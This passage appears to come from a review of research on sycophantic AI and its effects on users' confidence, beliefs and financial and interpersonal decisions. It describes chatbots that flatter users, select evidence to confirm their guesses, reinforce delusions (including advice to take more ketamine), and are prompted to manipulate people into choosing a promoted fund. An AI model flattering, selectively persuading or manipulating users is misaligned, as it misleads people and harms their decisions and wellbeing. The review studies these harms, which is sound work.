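The third study, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), examined AI-written summaries, not conversations. Computer scientists at UC San Diego had language models summarise product reviews and news interviews, then checked whether the summaries were more positive or negative than the originals. Averaged over all the models, the sentiment changed in 26% of cases.

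Alessa and colleagues added an experiment after a peer reviewer objected that nobody had shown that such changes affect decisions. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or AI summaries of reviews. They said they would buy the product 84% of the time after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

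The university and the paper's abstract describe people as 32% more likely to buy. But the purchase rates were 52% and 84%, a difference of 32 percentage points and a relative increase of about 62%. The reported p-value is probably too small. The test statistic implies around 660 purchase decisions, or nine or ten per person, but a simple chi-squared test assumes that each decision came from a different person. The difference would probably still be significant in a test that accounted for repeated decisions by the same person.

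The experiment doesn't show how often shoppers would meet this effect, because the researchers deliberately chose summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review positive. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), breaks down the changes for four models. Only about 4% of the product reviews became positive in this way. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less keen to buy. These rates are approximate, because another language model labelled the sentiment, and its labels matched customers' star ratings 92% of the time.

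The experiment cannot show whether the extra purchases came from changed beliefs about the product or from something else, because its reported outcomes are the decision to buy and the price, and neither is a belief. Changed beliefs are the obvious explanation, since a reader whose summary leaves out the complaints about a headset will think it is a better headset. But an upbeat summary might also make people surer of their judgment, or make a bad purchase feel less likely to annoy them. The choices were also hypothetical, which puts them on the lowest rung.

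The comparison group adds another uncertainty, because a summary is shorter than a review as well as more positive, and shorter text alone might make people readier to buy. The peer reviewer also pointed out that the paper never compares the models with human summarisers, and Alessa and colleagues agreed that they could not show whether people would do better. Comparing each summary with one of the same length that kept the review's complaints would isolate the effect of the change in sentiment. If the researchers also asked readers how good they thought the product was, they could see how much of the extra buying came from a higher opinion of it.

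## Do conversations make people surer without making them more accurate?

An assistant in a conversation can choose its evidence after the user has said what she thinks, unlike a one-sided product summary, which misleads every reader in the same way. Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that choosing evidence this way is enough to make a perfectly logical person surer without bringing her closer to the truth.

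### Evidence that fits the guess

Suppose a woman wants to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. She gives a 60% chance to "even numbers that go up by two" and 40% to "any three even numbers". The second rule is right. She tells an assistant that she favors the first and asks for another example. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that one in five sets of three even numbers goes up by two.

An honest assistant ignores her guess and draws an example from the real rule. Four times in five she sees something like 8-2-20, which eliminates the narrower rule. A sycophantic assistant draws its example from whichever rule she named. If she named the narrower one, she sees something like 8-10-12. She takes this for an ordinary example, which the narrower rule would always produce and the broader rule would produce only one time in five. By Bayes' rule, her belief in the narrower rule becomes

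0.6 × 1 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.88

If she names the same rule again and gets another example that fits it, her confidence reaches 97%. Both examples obey the real rule, and her arithmetic is correct. Her only mistake is treating the examples as independent evidence, when the assistant would have found one to fit whatever rule she named.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that such an assistant teaches people nothing on average, assuming that the probability of a person naming a rule equals their belief in it. In the example, 60% of people name the narrower rule, which is wrong, and see a sequence that fits it. The other 40% name the broader rule, and a fifth of them see a sequence that also fits the narrower one. So 68% of people end up 88% sure of the wrong rule, and the remaining 32% eliminate it. The average belief in the wrong rule is 0.68 × 0.88, or about 60%, which is where it started.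 With the honest assistant, it would have fallen to about 18%.

That balance depends on the assumption about what people say. If everyone named the rule they thought most likely, they would all end up 88% sure of the wrong rule, and the average would move away from the truth.

### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, using a version of a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. GPT-5.1 supplied the later sequences, following instructions that differed between groups.

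| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the chatbot praised people's thinking but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% found the rule.

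The chatbot without special instructions did about as badly as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. The researchers call the two statistically equivalent, but for discovery their test allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, twice the uninstructed group's success rate. The comparison with random sequences is much clearer for both discovery and confidence.

Most of the gap in confidence comes from people who saw random sequences and became less sure of their guesses. The ordinary chatbot raised confidence by only 5 points, so it mainly left wrong guesses in place. More people dropped out of the random group before the final rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group), but this can't explain the gap. Even if everyone who left had kept their original confidence, the random group's average would still have fallen by about 48 points.

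Every group used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better alone. They might not have, since people in Wason's original task made up their own test sequences and mostly chose ones that fit their guess. The study also didn't measure any actions, and participants received the same $1.10 whether they were right or wrong.

### A model of "delusional spiraling"

Some people have become certain of outlandish beliefs during long conversations with chatbots, and a few have acted on them. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, took more ketamine and cut off his family on a chatbot's advice. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how people might become this certain.

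The simulated user wants to know whether, for example, vaccines are safe, and starts out 50% sure that they are. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion, choosing each side with probability equal to her belief in it. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth 60% of the time. With probability π, it replies sycophantically, making whichever claim will most strengthen the opinion she just stated, even if the claim is false. Otherwise, it reports one of the two pieces of evidence at random. She believes the chatbot is always impartial and updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

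Each reply multiplies or divides her odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. To become 99% sure of the falsehood, she needs odds of 99 to 1. That takes 12 more replies for it than against it, because 1.5 to the power 12 is about 130. Chandra and colleagues call reaching this level of certainty in a falsehood a catastrophic spiral. In 10,000 simulated conversations at each level of π, it almost never happened with an impartial chatbot and happened about half the time with one that was always sycophantic. Even at π = 0.1, the rate was significantly above the impartial baseline.

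Two remedies helped but did not solve the problem. A chatbot that could state only true facts caused fewer spirals, but it could still pick the facts that suited the user. A user who suspected sycophancy and estimated its level as she went along also did better. Konigsberg (2026) reran the model in *The Sycophancy Externality* and found that suspicion cut the spiral rate at high sycophancy from about 45% to nearly zero. Suspicion worked less well at moderate levels, where Chandra and colleagues' suspicious user still spiraled more often than with an impartial chatbot, and a chatbot that selected true facts misled her more often than one that made things up.

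The model proves that a careful reasoner can end up certain of something false if she misjudges how a chatbot chooses its replies. It can't show how often this happens to real people because it contains no human data. The simulated user starts with a 50% belief, which is high for an outlandish idea. Someone who started at 1% would need 23 more replies in favor than against. The simulated user also has no friends to ask and never ends the conversation.

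Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist, but that seems wrong for the user who trusts the chatbot completely. Earlier research found that real people usually move only about a third of the way toward an adviser's opinion, and this stubbornness would slow a spiral.

The 99% cutoff is also a choice. Chandra and colleagues mean it to mark the point where someone might do something dangerous, such as cancel a vaccination, but under the threshold model that point depends on what the person thinks she could gain or lose. If she would cancel at 90%, six more replies in favor than against would be enough.

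Some evidence comes from real conversations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 390,447 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use seemed to have set off delusions. A language model labeled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. Taking the chatbot's earlier delusional messages into account made users' delusional messages much easier to predict. Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbots, whose weaker influence on users lasted longer. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, an analysis of logs from the same project, found that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages.

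A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove causation. Many participants came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, and the study had no comparison group. The labels were also rough, since about a third of the user messages that the model flagged as delusional were not judged delusional by most human raters.

### Flattery, facts and tone

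A chatbot's choice of facts may increase people's certainty more than its praise does. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, people discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their views, challenged them or had no special instructions, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. Validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and challenging ones did the reverse.

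The third experiment separated facts from validation by having some chatbots affirm or disagree without giving facts. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on certainty, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the chat. People also tended to see the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, so they had little reason to discount the facts.

People who talked about politics with sycophantic chatbots rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This is evidence of overconfidence, because a short chat about politics is unlikely to have made them more intelligent. Greater certainty about gun control is weaker evidence, because the issue has no agreed correct answer and being more certain about it is not necessarily overconfidence.

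In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied the detail and tone of AI replies separately. They had 304 people judge 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a slider from 0 to 100%, read an AI reply to each, and set the slider again. Some replies gave one fact and one source, while others gave several of each along with statistics. The wording was hedged, neutral or emphatic.

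Neutral replies moved people furthest toward the AI's position, by 15.6 points on average, compared with 13.2 for emphatic replies and 10.6 for hedged ones. Among brief replies, neutral wording about doubled the odds that someone switched sides compared with hedged wording, while emphatic wording had no clear effect on switching. Removing words like "undoubtedly" from an assistant's replies might therefore make it more persuasive. Among hedged replies, adding detail more than doubled the odds of a switch.

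In other experiments, style seems to affect calibration in some tasks and not others. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, reviews one with 301 participants in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In another, people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence the AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone. But *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions and found no evidence that they substantially changed how well confidence matched accuracy.

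### Giving up "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports five experiments from July 2026 in which Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked 3,132 people six questions about small details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that the researchers knew would get these questions wrong almost every time.

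In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The next experiment added money for half of its 812 participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. All participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

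| | Declined to answer | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI, no money | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No AI, money | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI, money | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

Access to the AI more than doubled people's confidence when no money was at stake and nearly doubled it when money was. By these averages, people playing for money lost about 6.4 cents a question with the AI, compared with about 1.3 cents without it. In a later experiment, where the advice appeared whether or not people asked for it, they still declined only 7% of questions with money at stake, compared with 39% without the AI.

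Saying "I don't know" lets people avoid committing to a weak answer. The possible loss and gain are both 10 cents, so by the formula from the first section, people should say it when their chance of being right is below 10/(10 + 10), or 50%. People who never say it have in effect lowered their threshold to the level of their weakest answer. In the paid groups, about 42% of the answers people gave without the AI were right, compared with about 17% with the AI, so people with the AI were committing at much worse odds.

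They may not have felt that they were. Someone who thinks she has a 73.5% chance of being right should answer even if her threshold is still 50%, so a mistaken belief could explain most of the result. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold, but acknowledge that people may simply have trusted the AI. If people who are 40% confident decline less often with the AI, that would point to a lower threshold.

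Participants may also have had some reason to trust the model. They did not know that the researchers had chosen questions to make it fail, and people used to good answers from assistants had some reason to expect another. Several stronger models often got all but the hardest question right. The experiments did not test whether people are as ready to answer instead of saying "I don't know" when the advice is usually right. Answering would often be sensible in that case.

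### From confidence to action

Most of these studies can't show whether greater confidence changes what people do. Batista and Griffiths collected only guesses and ratings. Rathje and colleagues let people choose which chatbot to talk to, but did not report whether people acted on the political issues they discussed. Wu and colleagues paid a bonus for accurate fact-checking, so those judgments were incentivised choices, but participants could not abstain.

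The paid film questions come closer, because people had to decide whether to commit as well as say how sure they were. But access to the AI changed both at once, so it can't show that one caused the other. The effects of payment are more informative. Without the AI, payment raised confidence by 8 points, yet people declined slightly more questions, although that difference was not significant. With the AI, payment left confidence about the same, but people consulted the model less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4) and gave more right answers. In both cases, the change in confidence would have been a poor guide to the change in behaviour.

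Asking people how confident they are may itself affect whether they answer. Unpaid participants without the AI declined to answer 17% of questions when researchers asked for confidence ratings, and between 32% and 44% in the four experiments without ratings. Other differences between the experiments could be responsible, but Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that the rating encouraged guessing and dropped it from the later experiments.

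*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) measured two other actions, asking for advice and copying it. Participants planned events such as a camping trip, and the most complete plan for each event won $10. In the first experiment, 200 people could ask for AI advice, and did so for 81% of the events. They asked less often when they were confident in their own planning. This fits the confidence route, in which people who feel sure stop looking for more information, although confident planners may differ from less confident ones in other ways.

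In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to see advice or work alone. The plans of people who saw the advice covered 55.5% of the steps in a model plan, compared with 43.5% for people working alone. However, the researchers had removed three important steps from the advice, and seeing it made people less likely to think of those steps themselves. They included 17.9% of the missing steps, compared with 24.7% for people working alone.

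In Colombatto and colleagues' data, seeing advice raised self-confidence only among people who began unsure, which is narrower than their conclusion that it raised people's confidence in themselves. Those who began unsure ended up somewhat surer than similar people without advice, while those who began sure ended up less sure. For someone with average starting confidence, advice made no detectable difference (p = 0.999). The evidence on calibration, or how well confidence matched the completeness of people's plans, is also mixed. When people chose whether to get advice, the more confident advice-takers wrote less complete plans. When advice was randomly assigned, it had no clear effect on calibration.

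More confidence in their own ability can also make people follow an assistant less. Koch describes a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject AI recommendations they should have accepted. Whether confidence leads people to take more risk therefore depends partly on whether they have become more confident in themselves or in the assistant.

### When people should be surer

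In Wu and colleagues' fact-checking task, the AI was always right, but the researchers did not tell participants this. The share of claims that people judged correctly rose from 63.3% to 80.0%, and their ratings moved toward the ends of the scale. They became surer because they had received good evidence, and anyone who acted on these new beliefs would usually have done better than before. Participants in the film experiments also trusted an AI without knowing how reliable it was, but they lost money.

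Help from a language model can make people more accurate and still leave them overconfident. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without access to language models. Those with access were more accurate, more confident and better calibrated, but when they said they were 100% sure, they scored only about 45%, compared with roughly 35% for the control group. In a study Koch reviews, people who used a language model to answer law-school admission questions scored about 3 points higher than a comparison baseline but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

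## Does an agreeable assistant push people further the way they were leaning?

Batista and Griffiths found that an assistant that confirms people's guesses leaves them surer. Such an assistant might also push their decisions further in the direction they already favored, making cautious savers more cautious and keen investors keener. The findings of two large studies from 2026 seem to conflict on this. In one, people who were told they had been right in a quarrel became less willing to reconcile. In the other, an assistant that mostly took the user's side still moved people's choices toward the middle.

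### Hearing that you were right

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models approve of what a user has done or plans to do. On about 3,000 requests for personal advice, people approved 39% of the time and the models about 87%. On 2,000 Reddit forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. On 6,560 statements about dubious actions, such as faking a supervisor's signature, the models approved 47% of the time.

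The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", is in percentage points and appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47. In relative terms, the models approved of people's actions in the advice requests more than twice as often as humans did. The human rate on the forum posts was 0% by design, and the paper gives no human rate for the dubious actions. The calculation leaves out replies that took no explicit position, which were more than half of each model's replies to the advice requests. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

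Three experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in total. In the first, 804 people imagined they had written one of four forum posts about a quarrel. The researchers chose posts where forum readers had blamed the writer and GPT-4o had not. In one, a man announced his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Half the participants read an AI reply saying they were not in the wrong, and half read one saying they were. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and whether they should apologize, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The researchers combined the last three ratings into one measure of willingness to repair the relationship.

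The second experiment showed 801 people similar replies and told some of them that a person had written the reply. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their past with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The conflicts resembled examples such as leaving a sibling off a party list. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), includes the chatbots' instructions. One was to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

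The table gives the difference between people who got approval and people who got disapproval, in points on the 7-point scales.

| Experiment | How right people felt | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply from an AI | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 |

All six differences were highly significant. Neither a warmer tone nor the belief that a person had written the reply changed either rating. In the live chats, the reported intervals imply an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations on how right people felt, compared with about 0.26 on their willingness to repair.

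Participants with imagined quarrels also wrote a message to the other person. Among those who had read disapproval, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval. Writing a message is a little closer to behaviour than giving a rating, but no real person would receive it, and the instructions in the first experiment told people to explain why they were "in the right or in the wrong".

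### Thirty decisions, many with real money

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 American adults ten decision tasks each, drawn at random from a set of 30. In 24 of the 30, the choice could affect what the participant or someone else was paid, and the researchers carried out one randomly selected decision per person. In the portfolio task, for example, participants split $1,000 between a savings account paying 2% and a stock fund, and could receive 1/350 of the portfolio's value a year later, or roughly $3. In the lottery task, they stated the guaranteed amount they would value as much as a 50% chance of $3. Other tasks involved sharing money with a stranger, estimating a tax bill or pricing two bags of coffee.

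Before deciding, each participant said which way she was leaning, such as toward the fund or toward savings. In some tasks she then decided immediately. In others she first chatted for about three minutes with an ordinary assistant (GPT-4o or GPT-5.2) or with a version given one extra instruction, to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The suggested opening message, which most people sent unedited, described the task and the participant's leaning.

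The ordinary assistant was sycophantic by the researchers' main measure. Another language model checked the transcripts against a list of arguments for each side of each task, and 62% of the arguments the assistant raised favored the user's leaning. With the extra instruction, the share was 77%.

Conlon and Schwardmann's regression compares how the chat affected people with opposite leanings:

choice = α + β₀ × U + β₁ × T × U + β₂ × T × D + error

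U is 1 for someone leaning up and 0 otherwise, D is 1 for someone leaning down, and T is 1 for someone who chatted. "Up" means toward the higher end of the task's scale, such as more money in the fund. To combine the tasks, the researchers divided each choice by the standard deviation of choices in that task's no-chat group. β₀ is the gap between the two camps without a chat, β₁ is how far the chat moved people leaning up, and β₂ is how far it moved people leaning down. The effect on polarisation is β₁ − β₂, the change in the gap, so a positive value means the chat pushed the camps apart.

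| | Ordinary assistant | More sycophantic version |
|---|---|---|
| Shift among people leaning up (β₁) | −0.113 | −0.012 |
| Shift among people leaning down (β₂) | +0.103 | +0.021 |
| Change in the gap (β₁ − β₂) | −0.216 | −0.033 |

Without a chat, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations, so the ordinary assistant closed about a fifth of it. The more sycophantic version had no significant effect on the gap, and its 95% interval of about −0.10 to +0.04 makes a large average widening unlikely. The extra instruction still affected participants by removing most of the ordinary assistant's pull toward the middle, and the difference between the two versions was highly significant.

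The result for the more sycophantic version also averages two models that behaved differently. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o still narrowed the gap by about 0.09 standard deviations, while that of the newer GPT-5.2 widened it by an estimated 0.03, which was not statistically significant.

Conlon and Schwardmann also described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked them how a sycophantic assistant would change the gap. 82% predicted that the gap would grow, and 10% predicted that it would shrink by at least as much as it actually did. Only six people predicted both that the assistant would narrow the gap and that sycophancy itself would widen it.

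### Why would a sycophantic assistant moderate people?

Someone leaning toward the stock fund has probably already thought about its higher returns. Hearing about them again adds little, while a single reminder that the fund could fall may be new. An assistant can therefore argue mostly for the option someone favors and still move them toward the other. In one transcript, a participant leaned toward savings. The ordinary assistant said this made sense, asked how a 15% fall would feel, and then suggested keeping a small part in the fund for some growth. The participant put $200 in the fund.

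Several results fit this explanation. In the seven tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary assistant. The assistant also moderated people less in tasks where its arguments were more one-sided. The balance of its arguments predicted this effect better than its flattery or agreement did. Rathje and colleagues similarly found that one-sided facts mattered more for political certainty than validation did.

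Extra thinking time may also explain part of the difference between the ordinary assistant and no chat, because people in the no-chat condition decided without a three-minute pause. It cannot explain the difference between the two versions of the assistant, because those chats lasted equally long. Conlon and Schwardmann did not find a larger effect in tasks where people took longer, but those tasks differed in other ways too. A group that spent three minutes writing down its own reasons would be a better test.

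### Surer of their side without moving toward it

After each decision, participants rated how certain they were that their choice was close to the best one for them. The ordinary assistant raised this certainty by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 in the others. The more sycophantic version raised it by 0.17 and 0.19. The more sycophantic version did not improve accuracy more than the ordinary assistant did, and may have improved it less. It reduced errors by 0.10 or 0.04 standard deviations, depending on whether the analysis adjusted for differences between people and tasks.

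A second question measured how certain people were that the right answer lay on one side of a cutoff, such as above $1.50. The more sycophantic version widened the gap between the camps on this question by a statistically significant 0.12 standard deviations. So it made people more certain that their own side was right, although their choices were no further apart than without a chat.

This is good evidence that confidence can shift without a matching shift in action. The extra confidence could still matter outside the experiment. Someone who feels surer about a portfolio might skip a second opinion or stop reading about the fund, as in the confidence route in the first section. Participants in these tasks had no such checks to skip.

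### A common shift toward risk could be hidden

Polarisation is the wrong measure for detecting whether an assistant makes everyone bolder. Suppose people leaning toward the fund invest $700 without a chat, and people leaning toward savings invest $300. If a chat adds $100 to both amounts, everyone takes more risk, but the gap is still $400 and the measured effect on polarisation is zero. The average shift depends on a different combination of the same coefficients:

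average shift = s × β₁ + (1 − s) × β₂

where s is the share of people leaning up.

Conlon and Schwardmann do not report average shifts separately for the lottery, portfolio and saving tasks, but their appendix gives β₁ and β₂ for groups of tasks. With the ordinary assistant, choices in the five financial tasks fell by 0.17 standard deviations among people leaning up and by 0.02 among people leaning down. With the more sycophantic version, they fell by 0.19 and 0.07. If about half of participants leaned each way, the average financial choice fell by about 0.10 standard deviations with the ordinary assistant and 0.13 with the more sycophantic one.

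This drop may reflect something other than caution. A higher answer in these tasks means putting more in the fund, saving more of a payment for a week, forecasting a higher stock market, estimating a higher tax bill or paying more for a hybrid car. Only the first is clearly a choice to take more risk. The group average would also fall if the assistant corrected people who had overestimated the tax bill.

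The seven tasks the researchers class as involving risk have the same problem. A higher answer means accepting more risk in the lottery, portfolio and production tasks, but less risk in two others, one where people state the odds they need before they will gamble and one where they store water in case of bad weather. If people shifted toward risk in all five tasks, the shifts would partly cancel out in the group average.

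Even the moderating effect is uncertain for these seven tasks on their own. The estimated change in the gap is −0.09, with a 95% interval from about −0.23 to +0.06. The researchers could calculate the average shift for each task from their existing data, but with about 170 people per condition in each task, they would reliably detect only shifts of around 0.3 standard deviations or more. Reversing the scales where higher scores mean safer and combining the tasks would give a more precise estimate.

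### Which differences explain the conflict?

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | People who got disapproval | People who had no chat |
| Main outcome | Self-ratings and stated intentions | Decisions, mostly with real payments |
| Subject | Personal conflicts | Money, risk, estimates, sharing and public policy |
| Length | One written reply, or eight rounds of chat | About nine messages over three minutes |
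| What users preferred | Approval over disapproval | The ordinary assistant, slightly, over the more sycophantic one |

The comparison group probably matters most. Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, so the gap of 1.03 points in their live chats could have come from either. For instance, if people would have rated themselves at 4.5 without a chat, approval might have raised that to 4.7 and disapproval might have lowered it to about 3.7, in which case most of the gap would come from the disapproving chatbot. The researchers left out a neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

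The two studies agree more when one assistant is compared with another. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the camps ended up 0.18 standard deviations further apart with the more sycophantic version than with the ordinary one. Without the no-chat condition, they would have found that sycophancy pushes people further the way they were leaning but missed that the ordinary assistant pulls them back.

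*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Cheng and Lee also worked on, did include a neutral AI. In one experiment, 1,099 people considered interpersonal conflicts. After one conversation, those with a sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more than those with a neutral AI, and were no less likely to consider that person's perspective. In a separate three-week study of 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic AI were more certain of their views than users of an AI that challenged them, but not significantly more certain than users of a neutral one.

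Both results suggest that criticism produced a good part of the earlier effect, but they aren't conclusive, because blaming someone else is different from feeling right oneself, and neither result measures willingness to apologize. The three-week study also found that users of the sycophantic AI had stronger intentions to act on its advice than users of the neutral AI. Agreement may therefore make people more willing to follow an assistant's advice without making them more certain of their views.

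The length of the chat probably doesn't explain the difference, since the largest effects in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from a single written reply. Real payments, which only Conlon and Schwardmann attached to decisions, could explain more. The ordinary assistant came close to significantly widening the gap in only one task, a hypothetical purchase of coffee. But that is one result out of 30, and the payments in the other tasks were small.

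The effect may depend on the subject, because an assistant can work out a portfolio's expected returns from a short description but gets only one side of a quarrel between friends. The user is most likely to have neglected the other person's view, and Cheng and colleagues found that their sycophantic chatbot mentioned it in fewer than 10% of its replies. People may also care more about being a good friend than about choosing the right savings split. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could have stronger effects on decisions tied to a person's identity. In their eight moral tasks, the ordinary assistant's moderating effect was small and not statistically significant.

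Ordinary assistants may also be more one-sided about quarrels than about economic decisions. When Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversation histories from their live experiment, both models approved of users' actions about as often as the sycophantic chatbot did. On financial and other economic decisions, 38% of the arguments from ordinary assistants in the second study were for the other side.

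### Do people want an assistant that agrees with them?

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because users like it. In their live chats, people who got approval rated the replies about 9% higher in quality than the comparison group did, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use the chatbot again. Here too, the comparison group got replies that treated their behaviour as unacceptable.

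Conlon and Schwardmann found that people did not want more agreement than an ordinary assistant gives. Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on 5-point scales. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later task, though this difference was only marginally significant. They cared more about which model they were using, and chose GPT-5.2 again about 5.6 percentage points more often than GPT-4o.

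Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and pick one to continue with. Most (54.6%) picked the sycophantic AI. They were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who picked the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice.

These findings are compatible if people like agreement only up to a point. People prefer approval to criticism or neutrality, but making an already agreeable assistant more encouraging doesn't make them like it more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have set their models near the level users prefer. They tested 54 other models, and all of them favored the user's side, but none as strongly as their more sycophantic version. The subject could also matter, since someone upset about a friend may want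 to feel understood, while someone estimating a tax bill mostly wants the right number. Ratings from everyday conversations would show which kind of reply users rate highest when they bring their own problems.

### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could resolve most of the conflict in the evidence by running the same experiment on quarrels and investments. They would recruit people with an unresolved quarrel or an investment decision to make, and record which way each person is leaning and how sure they are. They would then randomly assign people to write about the decision alone or to talk to an ordinary, agreeable, neutral or critical assistant. Over the following week, they would track what people do, such as whether they contact the other person or move their money.

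If the conflict comes from the comparison group, the agreeable assistant would have about the same effect as writing alone, and the critical one would make people much more willing to apologize. If it comes from the subject, the agreeable assistant would make people less willing to apologize than writing alone does, but would not push investors further apart. The researchers should report the average shift as well as the gap, in case every assistant makes investors bolder. They would need roughly 1,000 people per group for each subject to reliably detect a change in the gap as large as the one the ordinary assistant produced, assuming each person makes one decision and the spread of choices is similar.

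## When an assistant is told to push a choice, do people put money on it?

A company could instruct an assistant to promote the same fund or supplement to everyone, whereas an agreeable assistant starts from what each user already favors. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to an assistant instructed this way. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

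The study measured propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is how often a model tries to influence people in a given way, in this case with tactics such as frightening them or inventing a deadline. Efficacy is how often people change as a result. Propensity doesn't determine efficacy, because the tactics can fail every time and a model can convince almost everyone without them.

The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups of roughly equal size. Two groups talked to Gemini 3 Pro, a 2025 Google model, which had hidden instructions to promote one option. The instructions for one group also told the model to use manipulative tactics (the manipulation prompt), while those for the other told it not to deceive people or invent facts (the goal-only prompt). The third group didn't use AI and instead read six cards that also favored one option.

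### Choosing a fund and staking a bonus

In the finance task, 3,309 people thought they were testing an investment platform. Americans and Britons saw two funds. One held 500 of the world's largest companies and might gain about 8% in a good year and lose about 2% in a bad one. The other held newer companies in fields such as robotics and space exploration and might gain or lose 25% or more. Participants split an imaginary $1,000 or £1,000 between the funds, aiming for the highest profit over five years. They then either had at least five exchanges with the model or turned over the cards, and split the money again.

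After that they could no longer change the split, but they could ask to consult a professional adviser about applying it to their own finances. They could also keep an extra bonus of $1 or £1, or stake some or all of it on the split. The researchers told participants that a replay of past market returns would double the stake if the portfolio gained more than 5%, halve it if the portfolio lost more than 5%, and otherwise leave it unchanged. Participants learned only afterwards that there was no replay, so they made the choice believing that it affected their pay.

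| Finance task | Cards | Goal-only prompt | Manipulation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved much further toward the promoted fund, among people not leaning against it | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Switched to the promoted fund, among people leaning against it | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Staked some of the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |

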